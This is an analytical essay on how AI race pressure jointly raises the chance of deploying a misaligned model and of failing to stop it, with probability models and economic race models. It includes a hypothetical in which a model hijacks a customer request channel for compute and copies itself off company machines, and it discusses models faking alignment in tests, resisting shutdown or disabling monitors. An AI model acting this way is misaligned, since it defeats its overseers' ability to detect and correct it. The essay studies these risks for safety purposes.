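# Competitive race pressure as a shared cause of misaligned AI deployment and weak response

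## Misaligned deployment, response capacity and the pressure that affects both

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developer did not intend and would reject. Researchers who estimate the chance of a catastrophe from such systems often multiply the probability that a developer deploys one by the probability that the people who could stop it then fail to do so in time. By this reasoning, a society with mediocre testing and a mediocre response can still be fairly safe, since both have to fail before a catastrophe happens.

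A developer with a close rival has a reason to cut testing short and, once customers depend on the model, much the same reason to keep it running despite doubts about it. If competition weakens both testing and response, misaligned models will tend to be deployed in the same cases where nobody stops them. Multiplying the average probability of a misaligned deployment by the average probability of a failed response will then underestimate the risk.

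### An example

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, imagine an incident a week after a company releases a general-purpose language model to the public. A user asks the model to develop a universal antiviral drug. One running copy works out that it needs more computing power, hacks into the channel that carries customers' requests to other copies, and replaces those requests with pieces of its own problem. Customers start to get answers about biology to unrelated questions. When bad answers pass a set limit, the system automatically cuts off all but a few essential users, and by five in the morning the night team has concluded that somebody is hacking the service. While the chief executive is asleep, the team's leader follows a prepared plan and shuts the model down, before anyone knows that the model did the hacking.

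That story begins with the model already on the market, but it could start earlier. Suppose the company had planned eight weeks of testing, then cut it to three after a rival announced a launch date. One of the tests it dropped would have shown the model trying to get more computing power when it ran short.

Suppose instead that the night leader knows that the rival's product came out on Monday, that a day offline will send large customers to the rival, and that the fault might be an ordinary bug. The leader waits for the executives to wake up, and by then the model has copied itself to machines that the company does not control. The model is the same in both endings, but in the second the people in charge expected a day offline to cost them more. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, writes that a laboratory can simply shut down a system it notices trying to open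 a Bitcoin wallet, whereas a system that has spread to an unknown number of computers might be very hard to eradicate.

### The terms

A misaligned deployment happens when a developer, knowingly or not, puts a misaligned system into use, publicly or inside its own organisation. Carlsmith expects few people to deploy a system that visibly misbehaves, because it would be useless to them. He worries more about systems that do well in every test but go wrong on something the tests did not cover, or that behave well during testing in order to get out of it.

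Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for its own work, before or without public release. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public got it. The internal version may also be less restricted. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which companies often use for research, and internal systems with permission to change experimental code or start training runs. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argue that competition favours internal use, because a company that automates its own AI research pulls further ahead and may prefer to keep its best system to itself. Internal use also makes a response harder, because an internal model has no customers to notice that something is wrong, as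 customers did in the antiviral story.

A system that breaks out of its test environment is a borderline case of deployment, since nobody has put it into use. Carlsmith calls this "unintentional deployment". Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that races make it more likely, because security against accidental deployment is hard to build in a hurry. Stopping the system afterwards is much the same problem whether or not its deployment was intended.

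This section uses p for the probability of a misaligned deployment, for one model or over a stated period, and q for the probability of catastrophe given a misaligned deployment. It follows O'Brien and colleagues in using "catastrophe" to mean something on the scale of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. Because q is a conditional probability, it covers only cases in which a misaligned deployment has happened, just as the chance that a car crash kills the driver covers only journeys with a crash. It does not measure how often developers deploy misaligned systems.

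Both p and q depend on how broadly one defines a misaligned deployment. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade losses of control over AI by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. They put "deviations", which cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain, at the mild end. Counting every deviation caused by misalignment as a misaligned deployment gives a high p and a very low q, while counting only systems capable of serious harm gives the reverse. An estimate of q is therefore hard to interpret without the p estimated under the same definition.

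Response capacity is the ability of developers, governments and others to notice a misaligned deployment, disclose it, and stop or contain it in time. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, distinguish three ways it can fail: nobody sees the misbehaviour, nobody can trace it to the AI system, or nobody has the authority and access to intervene. Response capacity only partly determines q, which also depends on the system's abilities and access. A weak enough system may do little damage even if everyone ignores it.

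Race pressure (R) is the loss, relative to its rivals, that a developer or a state expects from each unit of delay. A company without competitors loses revenue when it postpones a product by a month, but its R is close to zero because no rival gains on it. R is also close to zero if every rival has to wait the same month. R is high when a competitor is a few weeks behind and customers switch easily.

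Under this definition, the delay can come before or after deployment. Three extra weeks of testing are a delay, and so are three weeks in which a withdrawn model earns nothing while its users try another one. Withdrawal can do further damage by breaking products that customers have built on the model. But in both cases the developer loses time to a rival, which is why both p and q may depend on R.

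### Who can respond

Four responses matter most once a misaligned system is in use: rollback, shutdown, disclosure and government intervention. (Developers also have milder restrictions, such as limits on who may use a model and how often.)

Rollback means returning to an earlier version. The developer decides whether to do it, and it works only while the developer controls access. Once outsiders can download a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), nobody can recall the copies. The earlier version also has to be sound. In the antiviral story, the company refuses to fall back on its older models until it knows whether they would behave the same way.

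The developer can also shut a model down. Most AI deployments, especially large ones, run on computing clusters owned by cloud companies, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that these companies could help enforce a shutdown.

More people can disclose a fault. A developer can tell regulators, customers, the public, or other developers whose models may share it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes public documents, such as the system cards that developers publish about their models, from the private periodic reports that regulators receive under rules such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Users, journalists and employees can also report a fault. With an internal deployment, the only others who can do so are employees and any outside evaluators the company has let in.

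A government can press or order a developer or its cloud provider to restrict a model, or ask other developers to hold back similar systems. How far it can compel any of them depends on its laws. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues still listed the power to shut off misused models among the things governments would need. Intervention also depends on disclosure, and a developer's silence can prevent it because officials cannot act on a system that nobody has told them about.

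In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who is most responsible for addressing AI risks. The experts named the developers of general-purpose systems and the bodies that govern them, including governments and regulators. Companies and governments are also the two kinds of actor that can be in a race.

### Races between companies and races between states

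*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) discusses the corporate race and the military race between states separately, while Saeri and colleagues put developers and "state-like actors" under the single heading of competitive dynamics. The two races differ in ways that matter to whether anyone will stop a misaligned system, though a single heading is probably fine for a list of risks.

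A company that falls behind loses customers, investors and staff, and perhaps its lead in automating research. A government can, in principle, impose the same delay on every company in its territory. Companies would still lose something by delaying, but the rule would remove much of the relative loss, which is what R measures. It would not delay competitors abroad.

States fear for their military and economic position, and no authority can force them all to slow down, so they would have to agree to wait. A race between states also makes a government less likely to order a shutdown at home. In a purely commercial race, the regulator is not competing and can order one without falling behind. Once the government believes that it is racing too, it shares the developer's fear of delay, and a developer that wants to keep its model running can argue that stopping it would help a foreign rival. Commercial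 and state races can happen at the same time and involve the same companies.

### Three claims

With these terms the argument comes apart into three claims:

1. Race pressure raises p. Developers with a higher R test for less time or release on weaker evidence, so they deploy more misaligned systems.
2. Race pressure raises q. Once a misaligned system is in use, a higher R makes developers slower to roll back, shut down and disclose, and governments slower to intervene.
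3. p and q therefore move together: both are high where R is high, and both are low where it is low.

Someone could accept either of the first two claims and reject the other. On p, Carlsmith notes that pharmaceutical companies also compete to be first, yet this has not produced a race to the bottom on drug safety, possibly because markets, regulation and legal liability keep standards high enough. On q, a company that rushed a product out might withdraw it just as fast, since customers also leave a supplier whose product harms them. But competition can also raise q slowly, without any decision during a crisis. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes how, after a stretch without accidents, organisations or countries may relax existing safeguards to gain on those that keep theirs. In the antiviral story, for example, the night team could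 have lost its budget a year before the incident.

The third claim's "therefore" holds only if R varies between developers or over time, and if the same pressure raises both p and q. A constant pressure would raise both numbers but would not make them vary together. Different pressures might also affect each number. For example, commercial rivalry might shorten testing and so raise p, while fear of a foreign state keeps the government from intervening and so raises q. Both are race pressures, but they need not rise and fall together, and the strength of the link between p and q would depend on how closely they do.

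*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes two ways failures can be linked: one failure can spread and cause another, or a common condition can produce both without either causing the other. If a misaligned model switches off the software meant to watch it, the first failure has caused the second. That danger is already included in q, and it would exist even if the developer had no rivals. If a developer skips a test in March and leaves its night team untrained in April, both times to keep up with a competitor, the two failures have a common cause. The argument about race pressure concerns only this second kind of link.

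The claims about p and q have both been in print for years. Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that development races make a misaligned system more likely to go unrecognised. Carlsmith, who discusses only systems that seek power, treats deployment and "correction" as separate steps and considers how competition affects each. He argues that rivals may push a developer to accept more risk when it deploys, and that some actors may press on for competitive advantage even after clear warning signs. O'Brien and colleagues discuss the two effects together. They write that competition may lead developers to play down risks so that they can release earlier, which leaves more to correct after release, and that a cautious company that withdraws a model may lose out to a less cautious one that does not. They call the extent of the effect on early release "unclear" and see evidence on both sides. Sienicki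 and Sienicki write that competition may affect evaluation, the timing of deployment and the willingness to coordinate an intervention, but that each effect needs to be shown in the setting at hand.

Nobody in this group measured the two effects together, and we have not found a study that does. There are experiments on the first step. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, which bears on p but not on q.

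The paper by Kempkey and colleagues comes closest to treating the two problems together, but its shared cause is armed conflict rather than commercial rivalry. They consider civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers do not fight each other directly. They suggest that such conflicts could make the deployment of misaligned systems more likely and also increase the resulting harm, because the institutions that would have to notice and respond are weakest there. They regard this as the most speculative part of their paper and do not quantify it. They also allow that war might make commanders warier of unpredictable systems, and so less likely to deploy them. They do not model how their pathways interact, and they note that this could bias the result in either direction. Treating the pathways separately would understate the total risk if they reinforce one another, but could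 count the same risk twice if they have a common driver.

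## How a shared cause changes the probability of catastrophe

At a known level of race pressure R, a developer deploys a misaligned system with probability p(R), and a catastrophe then follows with probability q(R). The probability that both happen is p(R) × q(R). Anyone who estimates the risk from a whole industry, or from a company whose situation is unclear, has to allow for several possible levels of pressure and average over them:

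P(catastrophe) = E[p(R) × q(R)]

Here E[ ] is the average over levels of pressure, weighted by the probability of each, and "catastrophe" means one that follows a misaligned deployment.

The average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages. The difference between them is the covariance, Cov(p, q) = E[pq] − E[p]E[q], so the formula becomes:

P(catastrophe) = E[p] × E[q] + Cov(p, q)

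People who estimate the two averages and multiply them get the first term. The covariance is positive if p and q tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if R never varies.

The derivation assumes that the two steps are independent at any given R. This means that among developers under equal pressure, those more likely to deploy a misaligned model are no better or worse at stopping it. This is a strong assumption, because a company that is careless in testing may well be careless in responding to problems too, whatever its rivals are doing.

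Dividing the true probability by the product of the averages gives the dependence multiplier, 1 + Cov(p, q) / (E[p] × E[q]). A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations, and the coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean. So:

dependence multiplier = 1 + ρ × CV(p) × CV(q)

The multiplier can stay close to 1 even if p and q are perfectly correlated. When each has a standard deviation of a fifth of its mean, perfect correlation raises the risk by only 4 per cent. Pressure has to change both p and q a lot, relative to their means, before the correction matters much.

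The multiplier also cannot exceed 1/E[q], because it equals the actual probability of catastrophe given a misaligned deployment, divided by E[q], and no probability exceeds 1. Someone who puts the average q at one half can underestimate the risk by a factor of two at most, while someone who puts it at 1 in 100 could underestimate it by up to a factor of 100. The correction therefore matters most to people who rely on a good response.

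### Two levels of pressure

Suppose low and high pressure are equally likely, and p and q have the values below. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of the risk from any real developer.

| | Low pressure | High pressure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| q | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| p × q | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.0155 |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.06 × 0.175 = 0.0105. The true probability is 0.0155, so the covariance is 0.005 and the multiplier is about 1.48. The formula with coefficients of variation (CVs) gives the same multiplier. The standard deviations are 0.04 and 0.125, so the CVs are 0.67 and 0.71, and ρ is 1 because both probabilities are high in the same state.

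Out of 1,000 hypothetical deployments, 500 happen under low pressure, and 10 of those are misaligned. The other 500 happen under high pressure, and 50 of those are misaligned. On average, the 10 lead to 0.5 catastrophes and the 50 lead to 15, so the probability of catastrophe given a misaligned deployment is 15.5/60, or about 0.258. Averaging q over all developers gives only 0.175, which is too low because 50 of the 60 misaligned deployments happen at developers who are also bad at responding.

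The probability of catastrophe is 0.06 × 0.258, where the second number is the probability of a weak response given that a misaligned model has been deployed. Using the probability of a weak response under ordinary conditions would make the result too low. An auditor who ran surprise shutdown drills at a random sample of these developers would arrive at 0.175 instead of 0.258, because the sample would give too much weight to developers under low pressure, who rarely deploy a misaligned model.

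For the same reason, news of a misaligned deployment should lower confidence in the response. The news raises the probability that the developer is under high pressure from one half to five sixths. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes a comparable adjustment when it assesses a deficiency that could have affected all of a system's redundant components. It revises the probability that the components fail together, and it reports that this potential for joint failure often accounts for much of the deficiency's importance.

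The illustration uses one pressure for both steps. If commercial rivalry sets p and rivalry between states sets q, the two pressures may not match. Suppose each is high half the time, and they are both high or both low in three cases out of four. The correlation is then 0.5, the multiplier is about 1.24 and the risk is 0.013. If they match in only one case out of four, the correlation is −0.5 and the risk is 0.008, which is less than the product of the averages.

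### When the pressure is known to be high

Race pressure can greatly raise the risk of catastrophe even when the covariance is zero. If R is known to be high, p is 0.10 and q is 0.30. The covariance is then zero, the multiplier is exactly 1, and the ordinary product gives the correct risk, 0.03. That is thirty times the risk under low pressure, 0.001. Reading the multiplier of 1.48 to mean that race pressure makes a catastrophe about 50% more likely would therefore badly understate its effect.

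The multiplier can rise while the risk falls. If high pressure occurred in one case in ten instead of one in two, the risk would drop from 0.0155 to 0.0039, but the multiplier would rise from 1.48 to 1.86. The average probabilities would be lower, so the rare high-pressure cases would add proportionally more to the risk those averages imply.

For a developer in the high-pressure state, repairing testing alone lowers p to 0.02 and the risk to 0.006. Repairing the response alone lowers q to 0.05 and the risk to 0.005. Removing the pressure lowers both p and q, which reduces the risk to 0.001.

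Removing the pressure reduces the risk more than either repair alone only because it makes both repairs. A developer that repaired both steps but still had rivals would also reduce the probability of catastrophe to 0.001, although it might struggle to maintain the repairs while competition gave it reasons to undo them. Either repair alone removes at least four fifths of the risk. If removing the pressure requires a treaty and better testing requires a larger budget, it is reasonable to start with testing.

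### Defence in depth and the beta factor

Engineers in other industries have dealt with shared causes for decades because they rely on defence in depth, which means arranging several protections so that the failure of some does not lead to an accident. A nuclear plant, for example, has surveillance systems and emergency plans as well as reliable machinery. AI developers also use the term. Combining testing before release with a prepared response afterwards is a simple example.

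How much protection the layers add depends on whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add no protection.

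Real safeguards usually fall between these extremes, and Fleming's beta-factor model is a common way to describe them. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the model is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. It attributes a fraction β of each component's failure probability, Q, to shared causes that disable every component in the group at once, and the remaining 1 − β to causes that affect one component at a time.

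Suppose two safeguards each have Q = 0.1 and β = 0.1. A shared cause disables both with probability βQ = 0.01. Each also fails on its own with probability (1 − β)Q = 0.09, so both fail by coincidence with probability 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081. The total probability that both fail is about 0.018, compared with 0.01 for fully independent safeguards.

Shared causes matter more as the safeguards get better. If Q is 0.001 and β is still 0.1, the probability that both safeguards fail is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the independent figure of 1 in a million. With the same β, the probability that Dung and Mai's ten safeguards all fail would be about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10 billion. Almost all of that probability comes from shared causes, so adding an eleventh safeguard exposed to the same causes would hardly reduce it.

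For well-designed redundant equipment, β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, but it is larger when components share their environment, design or maintenance. For software it may be much larger. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimated β for a digital system that shuts down a reactor in an emergency, using a method that scores features such as redundancy, separation and safety culture. The method gives hardware a β of at most 0.3. They extended the range to 0.999 for software, because their system ran the same program throughout and they expected shared causes to be a large part of its failures. Copies of one AI model also run the same program, so shared causes may be a large part of their failures too.

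The beta-factor model also assumes that a shared cause disables the whole group, which is crude for ten safeguards. As *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) explains, the alpha-factor model instead gives separate probabilities to failures of exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. It separates a component's overall failure rate, for which engineers generally have plenty of data, from the pattern of joint failures, for which they have very little. Measuring how often pairs fail together is not enough to determine how often larger groups do, because the models in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* match for every pair of components but differ for larger groups.

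### Why testing and response are a poor fit for this model

The simple beta factor does not fit testing and response, even though they are only two steps. Bao and colleagues note that nearly all common-cause models treat the components in a group as interchangeable, like two identical pumps, but in the illustration p averages 0.06 and q averages 0.175. To reproduce the true risk of 0.0155, the shared cause would have to account for about 11 per cent of p and 4 per cent of q, so a single β cannot fit both.

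Testing and response also differ from redundant pumps, which are ready at the same time and can each do the job. Response starts only after testing has let a misaligned model through, and it depends on what the testers found. In the beta-factor model, a shared cause is an event, such as a flood that disables both pumps. Race pressure, by contrast, makes failures of testing and response more likely without making either certain. Even under high pressure, the developers in the illustration avoid a misaligned deployment nine times out of ten.

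Nuclear regulators have faced the first of these problems. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* explains that the agency's risk models usually group only redundant components within one system and assume they are equally reliable. A plant may have two emergency diesel generators and a third of a different kind for use in a complete loss of power. If the third is different enough to need its own failure data, analysts generally leave it out of the group, even though the same crew may maintain all three. NRC calls this "nonconservative", meaning it can understate the risk.

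Shared-cause failures can also affect unlike machines. In 1998, faulty pump packing disabled both motor-driven and turbine-driven feedwater pumps at one American plant. The models leave out most of these failures because the data are sparse and the groups of components would become too large to manage. The NRC also worries about the opposite error, because numbers from components in one reactor unit may exaggerate the link between components in different units.

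A β of 5 per cent, taken from pumps and valves, could therefore be too high or too low for AI developers. The covariance formula does not assume that the two steps are alike, but using it requires knowing how p and q each change with R.

### Shared failures among alignment techniques

Dung and Mai apply the question of shared causes to AI, but at an earlier stage. They check each of seven techniques for making a model behave as intended against seven failure modes, which they define as conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing.

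Three of the cheapest techniques turn out to share five of the seven. In the first, human raters score a model's answers and training rewards the good ones. The second replaces the raters with an AI system, and the third uses a weak supervisor to train a stronger model. All three may fail if:

- capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned;
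- narrow training on something harmful, such as writing insecure code, spoils its behaviour in general;
- judging an answer is about as hard as producing it;
- good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

A developer that combined all three would have fewer independent layers than it seemed.

Two other techniques avoid most of these problems but are expensive. One is "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and answers questions instead of acting. The other is iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier pieces for weaker systems. Dung and Mai expect private laboratories to be unwilling to pay for either because they would risk falling behind.

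If that is right, race pressure can do harm without making any single safeguard less reliable, by pushing developers towards the cheap techniques, which tend to fail in the same circumstances. In the beta factor model, the pressure would raise β and leave Q unchanged.

This still concerns only one side of the link between p and q, because the seven techniques all try to prevent misalignment before deployment. Dung and Mai deliberately leave out safety evaluations, monitoring and governance, so their table does not show whether a developer whose training fails also tends to respond badly. Shared failure modes are also not the same as correlation, since two techniques with five failure modes in common may still rarely fail together if all five conditions are unlikely. Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory". Their one suggestion that would help with response is to keep other alignment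 methods in reserve in case the current kind of model starts to resist shutdown.

### Three causal paths

If p and q do rise together, race pressure may not be the only reason. At least three causal paths could produce the same covariance, and they require different remedies.

Race pressure (R) separately affects whether misaligned AI is deployed and whether the response is weak. The argument relies on this common cause. As the derivation assumes, the covariance between the two steps comes from differences in R.

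*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that shows how far race pressure could change q with the model and the monitoring held fixed. The paper splits the risk slightly differently, into the probability that an AI system makes at least one competent attempt to cause a catastrophe and the probability that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. The second probability depends on the developer's "response policy". In the paper's simplest example, a developer that catches a clear attempt withdraws all its AI systems until somebody has approved a new argument for their safety.

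If attempts are independent, the probability that one succeeds before one is caught is P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]. Suppose 1 per cent of attempts succeed and the developer catches 19 per cent. The probability is then 0.01 / 0.20, or 0.05. If the developer dismisses seven out of eight warnings as ordinary bugs because it fears losing customers, only about 2.4 per cent of attempts lead to a withdrawal, and the probability rises to about 0.30. The true figure might be higher still, because Clymer and colleagues point out that a system that tries and escapes notice may learn about the controls and do better next time. It could also learn from an attempt that triggered a warning the developer dismissed.

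**Poor evaluation weakens the response directly.** In the antiviral story, the night team blames a human hacker. If the company had run the test it dropped, the team would have known what to look for. The missing test raises both p and q, even if the developer is willing to shut the model down. Race pressure may be why the company dropped the test, but dropping it because of a small budget or incompetence would do the same damage.

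If this path is important, better testing lowers the risk in two ways. In the high-pressure illustration, repairing testing alone left q at 0.30 and the risk at 0.006. If the better tests also gave responders enough information to halve q to 0.15, the risk would be 0.003.

But better testing can also raise q, because the flaws that remain are the ones that testers could not find. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 deployments are misaligned. Eighty have an obvious flaw and a 5 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe, and the other 20 have a hidden flaw and a 30 per cent chance. On average, ten of the 100 lead to catastrophe, so q is 0.10. If longer testing catches every obvious flaw, p falls from 0.10 to 0.02 but q rises to 0.30. The average number of catastrophes then falls from ten to six, a drop of 40 per cent, while p drops by 80 per cent. Where this effect is strong, p and q move in opposite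 directions and the covariance shrinks or turns negative.

**Even without competition, growing capability makes models harder to test and to contain.** A more capable model can do more things than testers have time to check, may recognise that it is being tested, and has more ways to get around people trying to stop it.

Clymer and colleagues' account of safety arguments makes the link fairly concrete. The easiest argument that a weak model is safe is that it cannot cause a catastrophe. This argument supports both halves of their calculation, since a model without the necessary skills will neither make a competent attempt nor succeed with one. Once models are capable enough, the argument fails for both halves at once.

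Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and the combined ability of developers and governments to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They also compare the time between deployments of important capability changes with the time needed to assess each change and respond adequately. If the time between deployments is shorter, new models can arrive before the response to the last one is ready. They add that this does not prove the safeguards inadequate, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour. They give no common scale for measuring capability against control.

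Differences in testing or capability can link p and q even among developers under equal pressure, a possibility the original derivation ruled out. The total covariance is then the covariance due to differences in R plus the average covariance at a given R. Only the first term would disappear if every developer faced the same pressure.

Ending a race would reduce risk less if capability accounts for part of the high-pressure values in the illustration. Suppose removing the pressure lowers p only to 0.05 and q only to 0.15. The risk would then be 0.0075 instead of 0.001, which is higher than if either testing or response alone were fully repaired. A race may also speed up capability growth, in which case ending it would help with the third path too, but only gradually, and it would not make existing models easier to contain.

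## Why a close rival makes a developer release earlier and stop later

The covariance between p and q depends on how strongly each responds to race pressure. Economists have mostly studied p, using models in which developers compete to finish an advanced AI system first. Nearly all of these models end when one developer succeeds, so they can explain why a developer would release too early but not why it would keep a bad AI model running. What a developer loses by delaying should affect both decisions, and a small worked example shows roughly how.

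The solution to most of the models is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing only its own. The competitors may all prefer another outcome, but none can reach it alone.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams trying to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winning team's system works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where the "enmity" e is 1 if the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

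Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. However, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

safety = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is one half. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If there are two teams and enmity is only one half, both choose complete safety.

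More information makes this race more dangerous, raising the chance of disaster from one half to two thirds in the two-team example. When every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its margin over the second team divided by the enmity, e. If it took more precautions, the second team could gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it. At full enmity, a leader with a margin of 0.1 takes a tenth of the possible precautions, while a leader with a margin of 1 takes all of them.

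In the model, teams choose their safety level before the system exists, and nobody can intervene afterwards. A misaligned system always leads to disaster, which is equivalent to setting q to 1.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a budget between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and the risk of "doom" once it arrives is higher.

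The expected value to a firm of achieving AGI also depends on the number of firms. It is positive below a critical number and negative above it, but firms race even when it is negative. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but it raises the risk of doom only when the number of competitors is above the same critical size. Below that size, extra computing power can lower the risk because firms have room to spend some of it on safety. A government that rationed computing power to slow a race between two firms might therefore make the race more dangerous. Here too, each firm chooses only once, before anyone has AGI.

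### Choosing when to release

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms that choose only when to release. The preprint has not been peer reviewed and is marked "preliminary and incomplete" on its title page. In the model, an AI system becomes better and less harmful the longer its developer works on it, but the first firm to release gets more than half the market. A monopolist would wait until the system's value was growing no faster than the discount rate, the rate at which later profits lose value to the firm. If a firm with a rival waits that long, the rival can release first and take the larger share. The first release therefore comes earlier than a monopolist's would, and the larger the first firm's share, the earlier it comes.

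The effect can be large. Suppose quality improves along the curve in Qi's example at a rate of 10 per cent a month, and firms discount profits at 1 per cent a month. A monopolist would release after 24 months. With a rival, the formulas give a first release after about seven months if the first firm to release gets 60 per cent of the market, and after about two months if it gets 80 per cent.

Qi also considers a compulsory wait between declaring a model finished and releasing it. If firms must freeze the model during the wait, they declare it finished earlier and release a worse model on the same date as they would have without the wait. This result assumes that nobody discovers anything during the wait that could block the release. Firms in Qi's analysis never revisit a release, so it has no response stage either.

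In Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the competitors are two states with an option to deploy AGI. The theory of such options usually recommends waiting when a mistake would be very costly. Tan argues that this reason disappears if the loss falls on everyone. Let A be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, a the probability that it is aligned and D each state's loss if it is not. The probability a rises with the time spent on safety research. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

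- Leader: a × A − (1 − a) × D − I
- Follower: −(1 − a) × D

A state prefers leading to following when A exceeds I / a. The loss D doesn't affect this choice because it is in both payoffs. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only when A exceeds a higher threshold, [I + (1 − a) × D] / a. Between these thresholds, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", states deploy at an expected loss because they expect to do even worse by coming second.

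For example, if I = 10, a = 0.8 and D = 200, a state deploys once A exceeds 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected payoff only when A exceeds 62.5. Doubling D raises this break-even value to 112.5 but does not change the value at which the state deploys. The game ends at the first deployment, so a state that then notices a problem cannot respond.

### Whether greater danger slows a race

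D cancels in Tan's argument only if the follower faces the same probability of misalignment as the leader. That assumption holds if the rival is about to deploy anyway. But if one state's waiting gives both more time for safety research, the state that waits faces a lower risk. D then no longer cancels, and a larger D is a reason to wait.

In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's more hopeful model for RAND, two states choose whether to accelerate, and mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that this model describes states deciding whether to start a race, while his own begins with the rival already accelerating.

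A race already under way can still slow down if developers can react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment and can pause or resume. Safety research, which neither firm controls, advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk grows as that firm gets further ahead.

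In the model's main analysis, firms look only at the current state of the race. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, firms keep pace with safety research, and all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what the firms expect of each other. The results differ from Tan's because here a leading firm that pauses reduces the danger it faces itself.

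The two models also differ from *Racing to the Precipice* on the effect of information about rivals. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early part of a race, when a leader may learn that its rival is far behind. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite result because the teams in their model choose only once. A team that knows a rival is close can judge how much safety to give up, but it cannot respond if the rival then speeds up.

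Fudenberg and Koh's model is the only one so far in which firms have a choice after a system is in use. They can halt further development, but they cannot withdraw the system or return to an earlier version. The existing system keeps earning money and creating risk until safety research catches up.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much of a race is due to rivalry. In its model, three laboratories move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses once how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. When the laboratories race, the transition takes 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the probability to about 4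 per cent.

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes as a scenario. The model separates two reasons for speed: a laboratory bears only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and arriving earlier improves its chance of a commercial prize. Removing the contest for the prize first closes over nine tenths of the gap between racing and the common rule if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, and 69 per cent of the gap if it is 25 per cent. These figures depend on which reason is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 and 44 per cent of the gap, respectively.

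Gan sets the contest's strength so that the laboratories race at an assumed speed. These shares therefore show how strong the contest would have to be to produce that speed, not how strong it actually is.

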